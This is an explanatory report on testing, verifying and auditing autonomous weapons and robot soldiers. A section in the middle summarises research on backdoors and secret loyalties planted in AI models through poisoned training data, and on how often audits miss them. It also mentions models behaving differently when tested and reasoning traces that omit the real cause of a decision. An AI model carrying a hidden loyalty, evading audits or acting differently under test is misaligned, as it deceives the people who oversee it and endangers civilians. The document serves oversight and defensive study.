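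The commander still has to decide whether to use the weapon in a particular place. For example, reviewers might find that a drone recognises self-propelled guns reliably in open farmland by day. A commander who wants to use it in a particular district at night must then judge whether conditions there are similar enough. The arrangement fails if she assumes that the reviewers have covered her situation while they assume that she will notice the difference.

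Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a system distinguishes soldiers from civilians so well, its record may be "more luck than judgement". He says that unless technical experts can show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure, reviewers may have to confine it to defence, stable surroundings or constant human control. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, they may have to reject it. His caution is sensible, but a long clean record can make luck very unlikely. The better reason for caution is that, without an explanation, it is uncertain whether the weapon will do as well in untested conditions.

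### From a legal rule to a test range

Nobody can run a test called "obeys the law of armed conflict". Lawyers and engineers first have to turn the law into requirements that a weapon can pass or fail. For the weapon in the farming district, they might choose these:

| Legal duty | Requirement | Possible trial |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives | Attack only objects that match a self-propelled gun in two successive images | Mix real guns with tractors, trailers and wrecks |
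| Avoid excessive civilian harm | Break off if there is a house within 150 metres of the target | Park a gun at various distances from a farmhouse |
| Cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Turn away within one second of a cancel signal | Send the signal at different points in the dive, with and without jamming |
| Spare crews who surrender | Break off if people near the gun raise their hands | Fly an unarmed version at a gun while actors climb out |

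Choosing 150 metres is partly a legal judgement, so the lawyers have to approve it. If they approve the wrong figure, the weapon can pass every trial and still attack unlawfully.

Simulation is the cheapest way to begin. Engineers can run a weapon's software through a million virtual missions, varying the light, the weather and the number of tractors. They can also simulate events too dangerous to stage, such as a crowd running towards the target. But a simulated tractor may not look like a real one, so engineers need to repeat some of the same situations on a test range. If the results differ much, the simulations are poor evidence.

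*Range trials* use the real sensors, with the weapon either unarmed or firing live ammunition at empty vehicles. Testers can't put civilians in danger, so they use actors and heated dummies, which may not look or move like frightened people. As with the language models discussed earlier, advanced software might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

A separate team should then try to *provoke failures* with decoys, jamming and hacking. In Buchan's example, an enemy alters a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. The team deliberately chooses hard cases, so fooling the weapon 5 times in 100 attempts doesn't mean that the weapon is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The team provides a list of faults for engineers to fix and of situations for the reviewers to forbid. The engineers must *retest* the software after changing it, since a repair can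 cause new mistakes elsewhere.

### What a mathematical proof can show

Testing checks a program in some of the situations it could face, while *formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that the program meets a stated rule in all of them. Engineers write the rule in precise terms, describe the program in the same terms, and use software to check that no input can make the program break the rule.

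Arkin's ethical governor would be a good candidate for exhaustive testing, because its decisions depend on true-or-false statements. If it used 20 of them, there would be 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A computer could check every one and confirm that the governor never permits an attack when a prohibition applies. Larger programs have too many combinations to check one by one, so engineers use logical arguments that cover many at once.

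However, the proof covers only how the weapon responds to its inputs. It can show that the weapon never fires when its navigation system reports that it is outside its boundary, but not that the reported position is correct or that the governor's map includes every hospital.

No proof of this kind can establish that a person on camera is a combatant. If a farmer carrying an irrigation pipe and a fighter carrying a rifle produce identical thermal images, a program that has only the image must treat both men the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. Even when the images differ, nobody can write a precise rule for what every combatant looks like, so engineers have no standard for proving the program correct. They can sometimes prove that slightly brightening an image won't change the software's label, which helps against some enemy tricks but doesn't show that the label is right.

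The campaign group Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that because formal methods are hard to apply to AI, evaluators rely mainly on simulations and operational tests, which give only a partial picture. Formal verification is probably best used on a small, separate program that enforces the boundary, the timer and the maximum number of attacks. Engineers can prove that this program works as intended, and it will limit the damage when the recognition software makes a mistake.

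### Three thousand clean trials

Statistics can show how much a clean test record is worth. Suppose a weapon has a probability p of making a wrongful attack in each trial. If the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a wrongful attack is

(1 − p)^n

Testers can then work out how high p could be before a clean record became implausible. The usual threshold is a 5 per cent chance:

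(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n clean trials, meaning trials without an error, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. From the fifty clean strikes by the drone in the first section, we can conclude only that its error rate is probably below 6 per cent. Three hundred clean trials would lower the bound to 1 per cent, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000.

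The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is. A weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have at most about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack. The figure doesn't mean that a weapon that passed has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, because that also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent of each other and representative of real missions. Three thousand frames from a video of one tractor are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Testing on 3,000 different tractors on a sunny range is better, but those trials don't represent conditions in a foggy valley where the enemy has put wooden gun barrels on farm trailers.

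The meaning of an error rate also depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose each trial is an encounter with one civilian, and the weapon wrongly attacks in 1 out of 1,000. If a drone with that error rate searched the town from the previous section and encountered all 980 civilians, it would have about a 62 per cent chance of attacking at least one of them (1 − 0.999^980). To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 19,000, and showing that would take about 57,000 encounters without a wrongful attack. A commander who is told "1 in 1,000" should therefore find out whether it means per attack, per mission or per person.

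### One failure, a new town and an update

A single wrongful attack considerably weakens the result. If it happens once in 3,000 trials, the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. The weapon can still qualify for the original claim, but only with more trials:

| Wrongful attacks during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
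| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

Testers should set the number of trials in advance. If they extend the test after each failure until the results look good, they give a bad weapon extra chances to pass. And if engineers repair the fault that caused a failure, the earlier trials tested a different version of the weapon.

A new environment can weaken the evidence from testing more than a failed trial can. Suppose only 300 of the 3,000 clean trials took place at night. Those 300 show a night-time error rate below 1 per cent, which is ten times weaker than the overall claim. If all the trials took place by day, they provide almost no evidence about performance at night. An army that wanted to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 for every combination of five kinds of terrain, day or night, and three kinds of weather would need about 90,000 clean trials (5 × 2 × 3 × 3,000). It could run far fewer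 if it assumed that performance in one setting predicts performance in another, but it would need evidence for that assumption.

Software updates cause a similar problem. Strictly speaking, the 3,000 trials tested the old program. Repeating them on a range at 20 a day would take 150 days, so testing could never keep up with monthly updates. Engineers can replay recorded sensor data through the new version overnight, which is a good way to catch old mistakes that have returned. But a recorded scene can't react to what the weapon does, and recordings don't include situations the weapon hasn't yet encountered.

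Lawyers disagree about which changes require a new review. Buchan would require one only after a material change, so making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't count. Australia plans to keep reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their working lives. The ICRC's test is whether the change affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets. That seems right, but with learned software it can be hard to know what a change affects. Engineers who retrain a drone to recognise a new type of gun might make it worse at recognising tractors. It would be safer to treat any change to the targeting software as material until retesting shows otherwise.

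A weapon that keeps learning in the field would be even harder to test, because its software might change after passing the tests. Armies can avoid this by freezing the software before a mission and testing each new version before release.

### How many mistakes are acceptable?

The law of armed conflict doesn't set an acceptable error rate. As the previous section explained, states disagree even about how certain an attacker must be in a single case. An error rate acceptable for a weapon defending a ship from missiles could be too high for a robot patrolling a market, because the ship's crew may die if the weapon doesn't fire in time, while the robot can usually wait.

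The number of wrongful attacks also depends on how often the weapon is used. If 1 attack in 1,000 is wrongful, an army that makes 50 attacks will probably make no wrongful ones, but an army that makes 20,000 should expect about 20. A government could therefore approve an error rate that sounds very low and still wrongfully kill many people by using the weapon often.

Many people would accept a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, but nobody has a good estimate of soldiers' error rate. To calculate it, an army would need to know how many times soldiers had to decide whether to fire and how often they decided wrongly. Armies rarely record the occasions when a soldier correctly held his fire, and many wrongful killings never come to light. The Pentagon at first defended the 2021 Kabul strike and admitted its mistake only after journalists had investigated. The survey of soldiers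 in Iraq that Arkin cites doesn't supply the error rate either.

Controlled trials could help test whether a weapon complies with the law. Suppose 100 soldiers each faced 30 staged encounters, with the same information a machine would have, and made 30 wrongful attacks in total. Their error rate would be 1 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 0.7 to 1.4 per cent if the errors were independent. If a machine got through 500 similar encounters without a wrongful attack, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.6 per cent, so it would probably be better than the soldiers at that task. Such a test is affordable, and armies that claim their machines are more careful than people should run one and publish the results.

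Comparing a weapon with human soldiers in a trial would be an incomplete test of legal compliance. Soldiers in a trial aren't afraid of dying, and they may be more careful if they know they're being watched. A machine can also perform better on average but fail in ways a person never would. Because of the duty to take precautions, a commander who has a safer option can't justify a less safe one by showing that it outperforms the average soldier.

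### Is enough testing taking place?

Human Rights Watch concluded in a June 2026 briefing that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. The finding concerns AI that helps people choose targets, and the briefing expressly excludes autonomous weapons. One of its examples is Britain's ASGARD targeting system, which had a contract in January 2025 and a prototype in a NATO exercise about four months later. That is fast, but a trial in an exercise is also a form of testing. The briefing contains little information about what tests armies ran, partly because armies keep them secret.

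Even so, its reasoning applies at least as strongly to autonomous weapons. An officer can sometimes catch a bad recommendation, but nobody checks an autonomous weapon's choice of target before it strikes. Human Rights Watch also warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. For instance, thousands of images of Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may do little to help test a weapon meant for a city where armed groups drive ordinary pickup trucks.

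The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) runs a Pentagon office that oversees the armed services' tests of major weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 after several testing scandals, including one over an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York. Operational tests assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat and whether it meets its technical specifications, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

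In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

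The Pentagon testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173, according to GAO figures quoted in a letter to Hegseth from members of Congress who oppose the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Staff also lost access to a central collection of test data for about two months. According to the letter, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. The cut in people was smaller than the cut in posts, since the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

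The office also oversees few of the programs the Pentagon is trying to field fastest. As of February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one accelerated route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

Legal reviewers rely on test results, and with fewer independent experts checking those results, a weak test is more likely to go unnoticed. The figures don't show that any autonomous weapon went into service untested. They cover weapons of every kind, the services still run their own tests, and the office doesn't carry out legal reviews.

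Hegseth replies that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Soldiers may indeed die while a better weapon waits for approval. But the members of Congress say that as of May 2026 the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the cuts. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) says its reviews assure commanders, the public and allies that British weapons are lawful, but the public cannot check this when the results are secret.

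An army that needs a weapon quickly can reduce the testing required by limiting what the weapon does. A drone with fixed software that attacks only warships in closed waters might need a few thousand trials in a handful of conditions. The same number would cover very little of a robot soldier's work. In one day the robot might search a house, guard prisoners and face a crowd, and each task could go wrong in ways its testers had not thought to test.

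## How can compliance and loyalty be checked once robots are in service?

A robot can pass every test and still break the law a year later, because someone has changed its software or because the testers missed something hidden in it. Inspectors therefore need to know whether the robot is running the approved software, whether that software contains a hidden loyalty or instruction, and what the robot has done. Someone also has to decide who may see this information. Existing cryptography identifies software very reliably. Finding a hidden loyalty is much harder, and attack records are of little use if only the people who ordered the attacks can read them.

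### Is the approved software running?

An AI model can contain billions of numbers, so inspectors compare a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a standard formula calculates from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, produces 64 characters from a file of any size. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Forethought recommends taking a model's fingerprint immediately after training, storing copies in several safe places, and regularly checking that the model still matches.

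The fingerprint has to cover everything that shapes the robot's behaviour. For a drone, that includes its library of target profiles, its map and the confidence threshold for attacking. A robot soldier with a language model would also need a fingerprint of its written instructions.

*Signed updates* limit what anyone can install on a robot. The army uses a secret key to digitally sign each update it approves. The robot holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them, and rejects any update without a valid signature. It should also reject older versions, or an attacker could reinstall one with a known fault.

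An army can require several people to sign each update to its robots. If a robot accepts an update only when three of five key holders have signed it, the president whose robots refused to fire on the rally would need three of them to agree before engineers could remove the refusal. This protects the public only if he controls no more than two of the five.

*Attestation* is a cryptographic proof of which software a machine is running. A security chip inside the robot holds a secret key that never leaves the chip. When the robot starts up, the chip stores the fingerprint of each program before that program runs. An inspector sends the robot a random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprints with its key and sends them back. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the approved list. Because the random number is new each time, a tampered robot can't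 reuse an old answer.

Attestation shows that a robot is running the approved software, but it doesn't show that the software behaves well. A robot that mistakes irrigation pipes for rifles will pass if the approved version makes the same mistake, and so will a robot that already had a secret loyalty when the army approved it. The check can also miss an attacker who takes control of a program after it has started, or a soldier who puts tape over a camera. Inspectors must also trust the chip's maker, since a dishonest maker could keep copies of the keys.

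Signatures have a similar weakness. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had slipped malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, an American company that makes network-management software. The update's signature was valid because it did come from SolarWinds, which had signed it without knowing about the malicious code. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, including several US government departments.

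### How a hidden loyalty could get in

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider tampering with training data the main danger. An attacker plants examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour, and the rest of its training leaves it looking normal. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. Forethought adds that the AI company executives it worries about most may have the authority to bypass their company's security. A foreign intelligence service could also break into the company, or a subcontractor could deliver a compromised component.

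The simplest hidden behaviour is a *backdoor*, in which a trigger sets off a particular action. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military system that avoids attacking any target with a certain visual marker. Such a backdoor wouldn't need a language model, so it could in principle affect a drone with ordinary image recognition. A machine with a more sophisticated loyalty would have no fixed trigger and would use its own judgement to find ways to help its secret master. Banerjee and Aarne think current models aren't capable enough for this, but a robot soldier might be.

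There have been mild real cases, including two from 2025 that did not involve weapons. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text let users get past the model's safeguards. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, people also found that the chatbot Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. Its maker, xAI, said this was unintended.

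### How well do audits find hidden loyalties?

Researchers test audits by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and seeing whether an auditor can find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such language models. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it not to disclose that behaviour. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

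The agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5 per cent of runs, and in 58 per cent when it had the most useful extra tool. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, the agent averaged 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

Those figures are on the high side because the agent had ten guesses and every model had something hidden. The test therefore can't measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a model with nothing hidden. But the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

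Repeating an audit helps less than the 35.5 per cent detection rate suggests. Five runs would find a behaviour 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.645^5) if each had an independent 35.5 per cent chance of finding it, but the agent found some behaviours almost every time and others hardly ever. Without extra tools, it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in one group of models it detected hidden opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16.

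Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which human auditors did better. Three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Forethought reports that teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

The study closest to the coup scenario gave more discouraging results. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help a particular politician, but only in certain circumstances. None of five standard ways of questioning the models exposed this loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom it served. When the auditor did know, the highest success rate was 17 per cent.

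The samples were small, with 30 responses for each method on each model. By the rule in the previous section, a method that detected nothing in 30 attempts on a model could still have a true detection rate of up to about 10 per cent on that model. The loyalties were also narrow and didn't always appear when they should have, which made them harder to find but would make them less useful to a plotter.

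Audits can also raise false alarms. In another part of the study, the auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances. The smallest model with the planted loyalty showed loyal-looking behaviour in 40 per cent of 20 conversations, but an untouched version showed it in 70 per cent. An inspector who had only the first figure might conclude that the audit had detected the planted loyalty.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that a loyalty has to serve somebody. Auditors can therefore test a list of plausible beneficiaries and compare the results with those for similar people. But they also have to cover the many circumstances in which a loyalty might show. Testing 100 beneficiaries in 100 circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations.

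Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate samples of the data for signs of concern. They compared three mixes of data. In the mix with the most planted examples, 5 of the 7 top-rated samples were planted, and in the mix with the fewest, 1 of 3 was. These numbers are tiny, but a single genuine find would be enough to start an investigation. They warn that a more sophisticated attacker might produce data that looks innocent. An army that buys a finished model may also never see the data.

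In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied that buyer's position using about 800 models with planted backdoors. Their auditor could examine a model's internal numbers and knew what bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy for comparison. Three methods that searched automatically for the trigger never found it. A simpler method, which tried about 24,000 candidates one by one, found it wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. They conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor, though some compromised models had become unusually easy to misuse in general, which is a useful warning sign.

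Some tools also detect only one kind of attack. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that one recent scanner can find only backdoors that an attacker planted by poisoning the training data.

A clean audit is therefore weak evidence of loyalty. Suppose an army thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its robots have a secret loyalty, and its audit detects secret loyalties 58 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is still about 2.2 per cent (0.05 × 0.42 ÷ (0.05 × 0.42 + 0.95)). With a detection rate of 22 per cent, it is about 3.9 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and the detection rates come from studies of language models on computers, not robots or weapons.

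Since audits may miss a secret loyalty, an army also needs to limit what a disloyal robot could do. Banerjee and Aarne assume that nobody may ever be certain an AI system is uncompromised, so they recommend monitoring systems in use and blocking harmful actions. For a robot, the small, separate program described in the previous section could do part of this by enforcing the operating limits. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that an attacker could compromise the monitor too, and advises governments to get their inspection tools from a different source than the systems being inspected.

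### What did the robot do?

After a wrongful attack, investigators need to reconstruct what the machine detected and what people told it to do. The killing of the family on the farm road shows what a useful attack record would contain:

| Item in the record | What investigators could learn about the farm road |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | Whether the pipes looked like rifles in the robot's images |
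| Classification | Whether the robot labelled all five people as fighters, including the children |
| Confidence | Whether the robot was as certain as its settings required |
| Applicable limits | Which area, hours and targets the captain had approved |
| Orders | What the captain ordered, and when |
| Human actions | Whether the sergeant opened the video feed or tried to stop the robot |
| Software version | Whether the robot was running the version that the lawyers had reviewed |

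These items would help distinguish a software fault from a careless order, which could decide whom a prosecutor charges. The robot should also record when it evaluated a possible attack but did not fire, so that analysts can calculate its error rate.

A robot that used a language model could also save its written reasoning. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives this as one reason AI systems could be easier to audit than people. The reasoning is useful for finding honest mistakes, but a model can leave out what actually led to its decision, so investigators should give more weight to the sensor data and the orders.

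Anyone who might face charges has a motive to alter the record afterwards. A *hash chain* exposes such changes by including the previous entry's fingerprint in each new entry. In this example, the fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22:00. Sergeant activates robot. Minimum confidence 0.90. | none | 7A3F |
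| 2 | 00:02. Five people classified as fighters. Confidence 0.71. | 7A3F | C915 |
| 3 | 00:03. Robot fires. No human command received. | C915 | B260 |

The robot fired although it was less certain than its settings required. Suppose an officer changes 0.71 to 0.97 to hide the fault. The fingerprint of entry 2 changes, perhaps to 48E2, but entry 3 still contains C915, so anyone who recalculates the fingerprints will notice the mismatch.

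A more careful officer would replace C915 in entry 3 and recalculate that entry's fingerprint. This would make the chain consistent again, but the last fingerprint would no longer be B260. Investigators can catch this only if someone outside the officer's control already has a copy of B260. The robot should therefore send its latest fingerprint to an independent office whenever it has a link. A fingerprint is short enough to send over a poor connection, and it reveals nothing useful about the images or orders behind it.

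A chain protects whatever the robot recorded, including its errors. If the software labels a pipe as a rifle, or disloyal software records a human command that nobody gave, the false entry will still have a valid fingerprint. A second recorder from a different supplier, connected directly to the camera and the trigger, would help because investigators could compare the two records.

The record may also disappear with the robot. An attack drone normally destroys itself, and jamming may stop it from sending anything first. Even if the last fingerprint gets through, nobody can recover the lost entries from it. An army could fit larger robots with a crash-resistant recorder like an airliner's, and a small drone could transmit a few images and its classification of the target just before the link fails. For a weapon that operates entirely out of contact, the record may end at launch, so investigators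 would have to rely on the orders, the approved limits and the wreckage.

### Who may look?

In the United States, several institutions could examine these records, but those with the fastest access are the least independent.

| Institution | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders | Can see their own units' records within minutes | May be investigating their own decisions |
| Military lawyers | Can compare the records with the orders and legal advice | Work within the services they advise |
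| Inspectors general | Can demand most Pentagon records, including secret ones | The president can dismiss them |
| Courts | Can order the parties to produce evidence | Act only when someone brings a case, and often defer on secrecy |
| Congress | Can issue subpoenas and withhold money | Needs a majority willing to act, and has few technical staff |

Commanders and their lawyers should check a robot's compliance first, because they can withdraw a faulty robot before it kills anyone else. Others should check too. In February 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, so a military lawyer who objects to a popular programme may reasonably fear for his job.

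An inspector general, who investigates misconduct and waste inside a department, can look for patterns across thousands of records. US law lets the defence secretary stop some of the Pentagon inspector general's inquiries to protect national security, though Congress must be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed that inspector general and more than a dozen others, and a federal judge later found that he broke the law by not giving Congress proper notice. An alternative is Germany's commissioner for the armed forces, who is elected by parliament, doesn't answer to the defence ministry, can visit units unannounced and takes complaints directly from soldiers.

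Secrecy is the most serious obstacle. Attack records could reveal how a robot recognises targets and how to fool it, so armies have good reason to keep them from the public. But secrecy can also hide mistakes. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the government withhold it as a military secret without any judge reading it first. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and, according to the families, no secret equipment.

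Judges and inspectors with security clearances could read robot records without publishing them. If a court stored the records' digital fingerprints, a judge could later confirm that the army had produced the original record and not an edited one. But storing the fingerprints wouldn't give the judge the power to make the army produce the record.

### Are Forethought's proposals worth the cost?

Forethought proposes that the American government keep comprehensive logs of its use of AI, give them the legal status of federal records, and have suspicious behaviour reported automatically to an oversight body. It also proposes stronger protection for national-security whistleblowers who talk to Congress, and more capacity for the Government Accountability Office to audit secret uses of AI.

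The logging proposal is the most valuable and probably the easiest to adopt. Officials may not destroy federal records without authorisation, so deleting the record of an embarrassing attack would be unlawful. Forethought notes that government contracts often require AI companies to keep no data. These companies therefore cannot act as inspectors, but the government can still keep its own logs. But logs take up storage, a spy could steal them, and a court could use them as evidence against the organisation that kept them.

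Automatic reports could easily overwhelm the people who receive them. If 1,000 robots each record 1,000 decisions a day, and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, an oversight body will get 1,000 false alarms every day. Reports would be more useful if they covered only a few unmistakable events, such as a shot fired inside the country, an overridden refusal or a software version that nobody approved.

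Whistleblowers matter because people sometimes notice things that logs don't record. Forethought notes that South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. A robot army would have fewer people who might refuse orders or speak up, so the remaining engineers and mechanics would need a safe way to report what they saw. Protecting them better would have few drawbacks, though some secrets might leak.

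The most expensive proposal is to buy robots from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised supplier couldn't give a plotter control of the whole army. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of delivering robots with a secret loyalty. An army with one supplier then has a 5 per cent chance that all its robots are disloyal. With three independent suppliers of equal size, that chance falls to 1 in 8,000 (0.05³), but the chance that at least a third of the robots are disloyal rises to about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³).

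A third of an army might be enough for a coup if the rest stood by. Loyal robots would stand by if, as recommended earlier, they did no more than refuse unlawful orders. Using several suppliers therefore protects a country only if human troops, or robots under lawful orders, can stop the disloyal robots, or if officials have an off-switch that the supplier can't disable.

The suppliers also have to be independent in practice. Forethought points out that if they all use one company's AI to design or pilot their robots, that company could compromise every supplier's robots. Three models trained on the same poisoned public data could also share a backdoor. And if a government let one company get far ahead, it might have no comparable supplier to turn to.

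Each supplier's robot would need its own weapons review and tests, so the 3,000 clean trials for each set of conditions would become 9,000. Mechanics would have to stock three sets of parts, and the robots might work together badly. But an enemy trick that fooled one model would be less likely to fool them all. Forethought accepts that safeguards can slow the adoption of AI and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

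Using three suppliers would be a reasonable expense for robot soldiers that could control a capital city, provided the army had first paid for trustworthy off-switches and attack records. The expense would be hard to justify for a ship gun that shoots down missiles, because the gun would be of little use to someone plotting a coup.

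## What do governments and their contracts require today?

The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which the department can change without asking Congress. The directive requires testing, high-level approval and designs that allow for human judgement, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would turn much of the directive into law. Some AI companies have tried to limit military use of their products through contracts, and the department has resisted.

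### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let the people in charge of it "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. A commander who chooses a stretch of sea, a time and a type of warship before launch may have exercised enough judgement, even if the weapon then picks the particular ship.

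Testers have to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The directive sets no maximum error rate and requires only that the armed services reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

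Many autonomous weapons also need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. Each time, two undersecretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design, the testing and the risk to people who aren't targets. They also confirm that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. This review must cover domestic as well as international law, so it is broader than the one Article 36 requires.

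An approval doesn't extend to a substantially different mission or environment. So if the Army wanted to patrol Chicago with a robot approved for foreign battlefields, it should need a new senior review, and its lawyers would have to consider the Fourth Amendment.

The directive has several exceptions:

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed robot soldier that selects human targets | Yes | Yes |
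| Drone that searches for any tank of a certain model | Yes | Yes |
| Missile aimed at a formation of tanks that an operator selected | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a missile attack | Yes | No |
| Unarmed humanoid that carries supplies | No | No |
| Landmine | No | No |
| AI agent that attacks computer networks | No | No |

The exception for the ship's gun is sensible, since the gun fires at missiles and a person can stop it. A similar exception for defending bases covers only attacks on objects, so a robot sentry that shot at people would need senior review. The exception for hacking is harder to defend, because the directive would not apply at all to the agents in the *Law-Following AI* story that drive a candidate's bus off a bridge.

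The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate testing rules.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the senior review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the earlier version of the process. In January 2023 a Pentagon official refused to tell campaigners whether any had. Experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) read the new version as permission to go ahead, provided a weapon passes the review.

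Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, told Schneider that it mainly governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. He said other Pentagon guidance and the country's treaty obligations keep people involved in decisions to use force. Cancelling the directive would therefore remove checks that could stop a bad weapon from reaching a commander, but unlawful attacks would still be unlawful.

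### What changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy ordering the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). In June, President Trump also told the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

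Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims the January memo apparently removed the requirement for human judgement. The memo's public text doesn't support this, because it mentions neither the directive nor human judgement. But it refers to a classified annex on special projects, which outsiders can't check. Hegseth also told the Pentagon's chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, so the requirement could be weakened later.

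The memo could also weaken the directive in practice. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". It also creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, which seems to include the directive's requirements. The undersecretary who sets up the board is also one of the three officials who decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development.

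The memo also orders that the newest AI models be made available to military users within 30 days of their public release. If such a model controlled a weapon, each new version could require fresh testing and perhaps a new senior review. The 3,000 range trials described earlier would take 150 days.

The directive was probably still in force in December 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) treated it as current policy that summer, and in July Tan called for an update to the Pentagon's definitions, not a replacement. The January memo also left at least some earlier guidance in place. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reports that an Air Force command's new AI strategy still tells staff to follow the department's 2021 responsible-AI guidance. None of this officially confirms that the directive was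 in force in December.

Press reports in June described a new document from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's most senior officers. According to the Russian news site Life.ru, it allows a move towards systems in which AI initiates actions while a person supervises. The document reportedly says American forces might need fully autonomous systems because of the speed of future combat and rivals' progress in AI. Life.ru quotes the document in Russian translation, so the English wording may be narrower. "Actions" also does not necessarily mean attacks.

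Even if the report is accurate, the document permits little new, since the directive already allowed a supervised weapon to begin an attack by itself. A Pentagon official also said that the technology now in use doesn't select and attack targets on its own. That can't be true of every American weapon, because the Phalanx can do so, but the official may have meant only newer AI.

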